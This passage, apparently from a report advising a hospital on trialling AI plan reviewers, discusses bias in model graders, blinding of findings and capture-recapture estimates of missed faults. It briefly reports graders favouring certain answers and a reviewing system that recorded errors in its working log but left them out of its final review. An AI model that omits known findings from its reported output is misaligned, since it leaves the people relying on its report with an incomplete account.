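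A majority vote among graders from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Asking a grader which of two answers was better increased the bias, so the hospital shouldn't ask a model to pick the better of two reviews.

Other experiments found no such favouritism. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), models graded answers to 24 exam questions and showed no preference for long answers or for answers from their own model family. Zubeldia and colleagues also found no sign that graders favoured reviewers from the same company.

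This is probably because these graders had the right answers in front of them, while Pombal and colleagues' graders knew the requirement but had to work out whether the code met it. The grades hardly changed when Lin removed the detailed marking criteria from twelve of the questions. But when Lin also removed the official answer, the graders' reliability fell from 0.888 to 0.628 out of 1, and the average score rose by about 7 points out of 100.

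Zubeldia and colleagues also found that graders agreed closely when they compared a review with the list of planted errors (correlations of 0.90 to 0.93), but much less when they judged whether an error reported in a clean paper was real (0.32 to 0.58). The hospital can therefore use a model to match findings with planted errors, but it should have people check the alleged false alarms.

Even the easier task needs some checking. One of the researchers marked 132 of the matching decisions on one paper without knowing the models' verdicts or which system had written each review. The researcher and the models agreed on 127. In the other five, the models credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

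Automatic graders without an answer list can raise false alarms. Chen and Qu built a detector for errors such as missing stop rules in investment analyses, and between 18% and 33% of its reports were wrong. A noisy grader can also hide a real improvement. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026), a model graded the same items twice, and its two sets of scores correlated at only 0.67. Its grading did not reveal a difference between two systems that exact-match counts showed clearly.

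The people and models that grade the trial should receive the findings without any sign of which review produced them. If one review comes as a table and the other as a paragraph, the format can reveal the source even after the labels are removed. Somebody can prevent this by rewriting each finding as a single plain sentence and shuffling the sentences for each plan before grading.

The hospital should grade only the output its staff would see. The best system in *ProReviewer* (2026) reported the planted error in 27% of 115 papers. It recorded some of the other errors in its working log but left them out of the final review, where an editor could have acted on them.

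### Estimating what nobody found

The overlap between two reviews of a real plan gives a rough idea of how many faults both missed, even without a list of planted faults to check against. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and tag some, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has tags.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 failure modes in a plan and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that they find about half of what is there. If their 10 are half of the total, there are 20:

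estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different failure modes, so about 4 remain.

*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that the formula assumes every item is equally likely to turn up. The two searches must also be independent. Reviewers usually violate both assumptions, because some faults are obvious to everyone and others are hard for everyone to find. They then agree more often than independent reviewers would, and the estimate is too low.

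In Song's data, the formula greatly underestimates how many errors remain. One review found 56 of the 150 planted errors, another found 64, and 35 of these were found by both. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of about 102 errors. The reviews found 85 different errors between them, so the formula implies that about 17 remained, but the actual number was 65. The unreliable matching program may have affected these counts, but an obvious explanation is that the reviews tended to miss the same errors.

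Some pairs of reviewers are more independent than others. Zubeldia and colleagues measured how much six reviewing systems agreed, beyond chance, on which astrophysics errors they found. The correlation was between 0.2 and 0.54 for every pair, so the formula would have given too low a total for every pair. For citation and numerical errors alone, which Skepthical and Claude Code checked differently, the correlation between those two systems was only about 0.04, so the formula should work reasonably well.

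False alarms have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. If two of the first reviewer's 12 items and two of the second's 10 are wrong, and none of those four was shared, removing them lowers the estimate from 20 to about 13. The estimate is also too high when the reviewers describe the same fault differently and the overlap is missed. Both lists therefore need checking and merging before anyone uses the formula.

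With such small numbers, one item can change the estimate a lot. If the reviewers had 5 failure modes in common instead of 6, the estimated number remaining would be 7, and with 7 in common it would be 2. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) recommends at least four inspectors for software. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes more complex versions of the method, which allow for some faults being harder to find and for reviewers differing in skill. Even these versions can't reliably count faults that every reviewer overlooks for the same reason.

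This makes it risky to stop reviewing just because further reviews find nothing new. *Context Engineering* (2026) suggests that two or three structured passes catch nearly all defects, but it applied capture-recapture to its observations afterwards and didn't test the claim against known faults.

In the clinic, two runs of the same model might list the same 16 failure modes. The formula would then give a total of 16, with none left to find. But neither run would have mentioned the medication list sent to the care home every Monday, because nobody had told the model about it.
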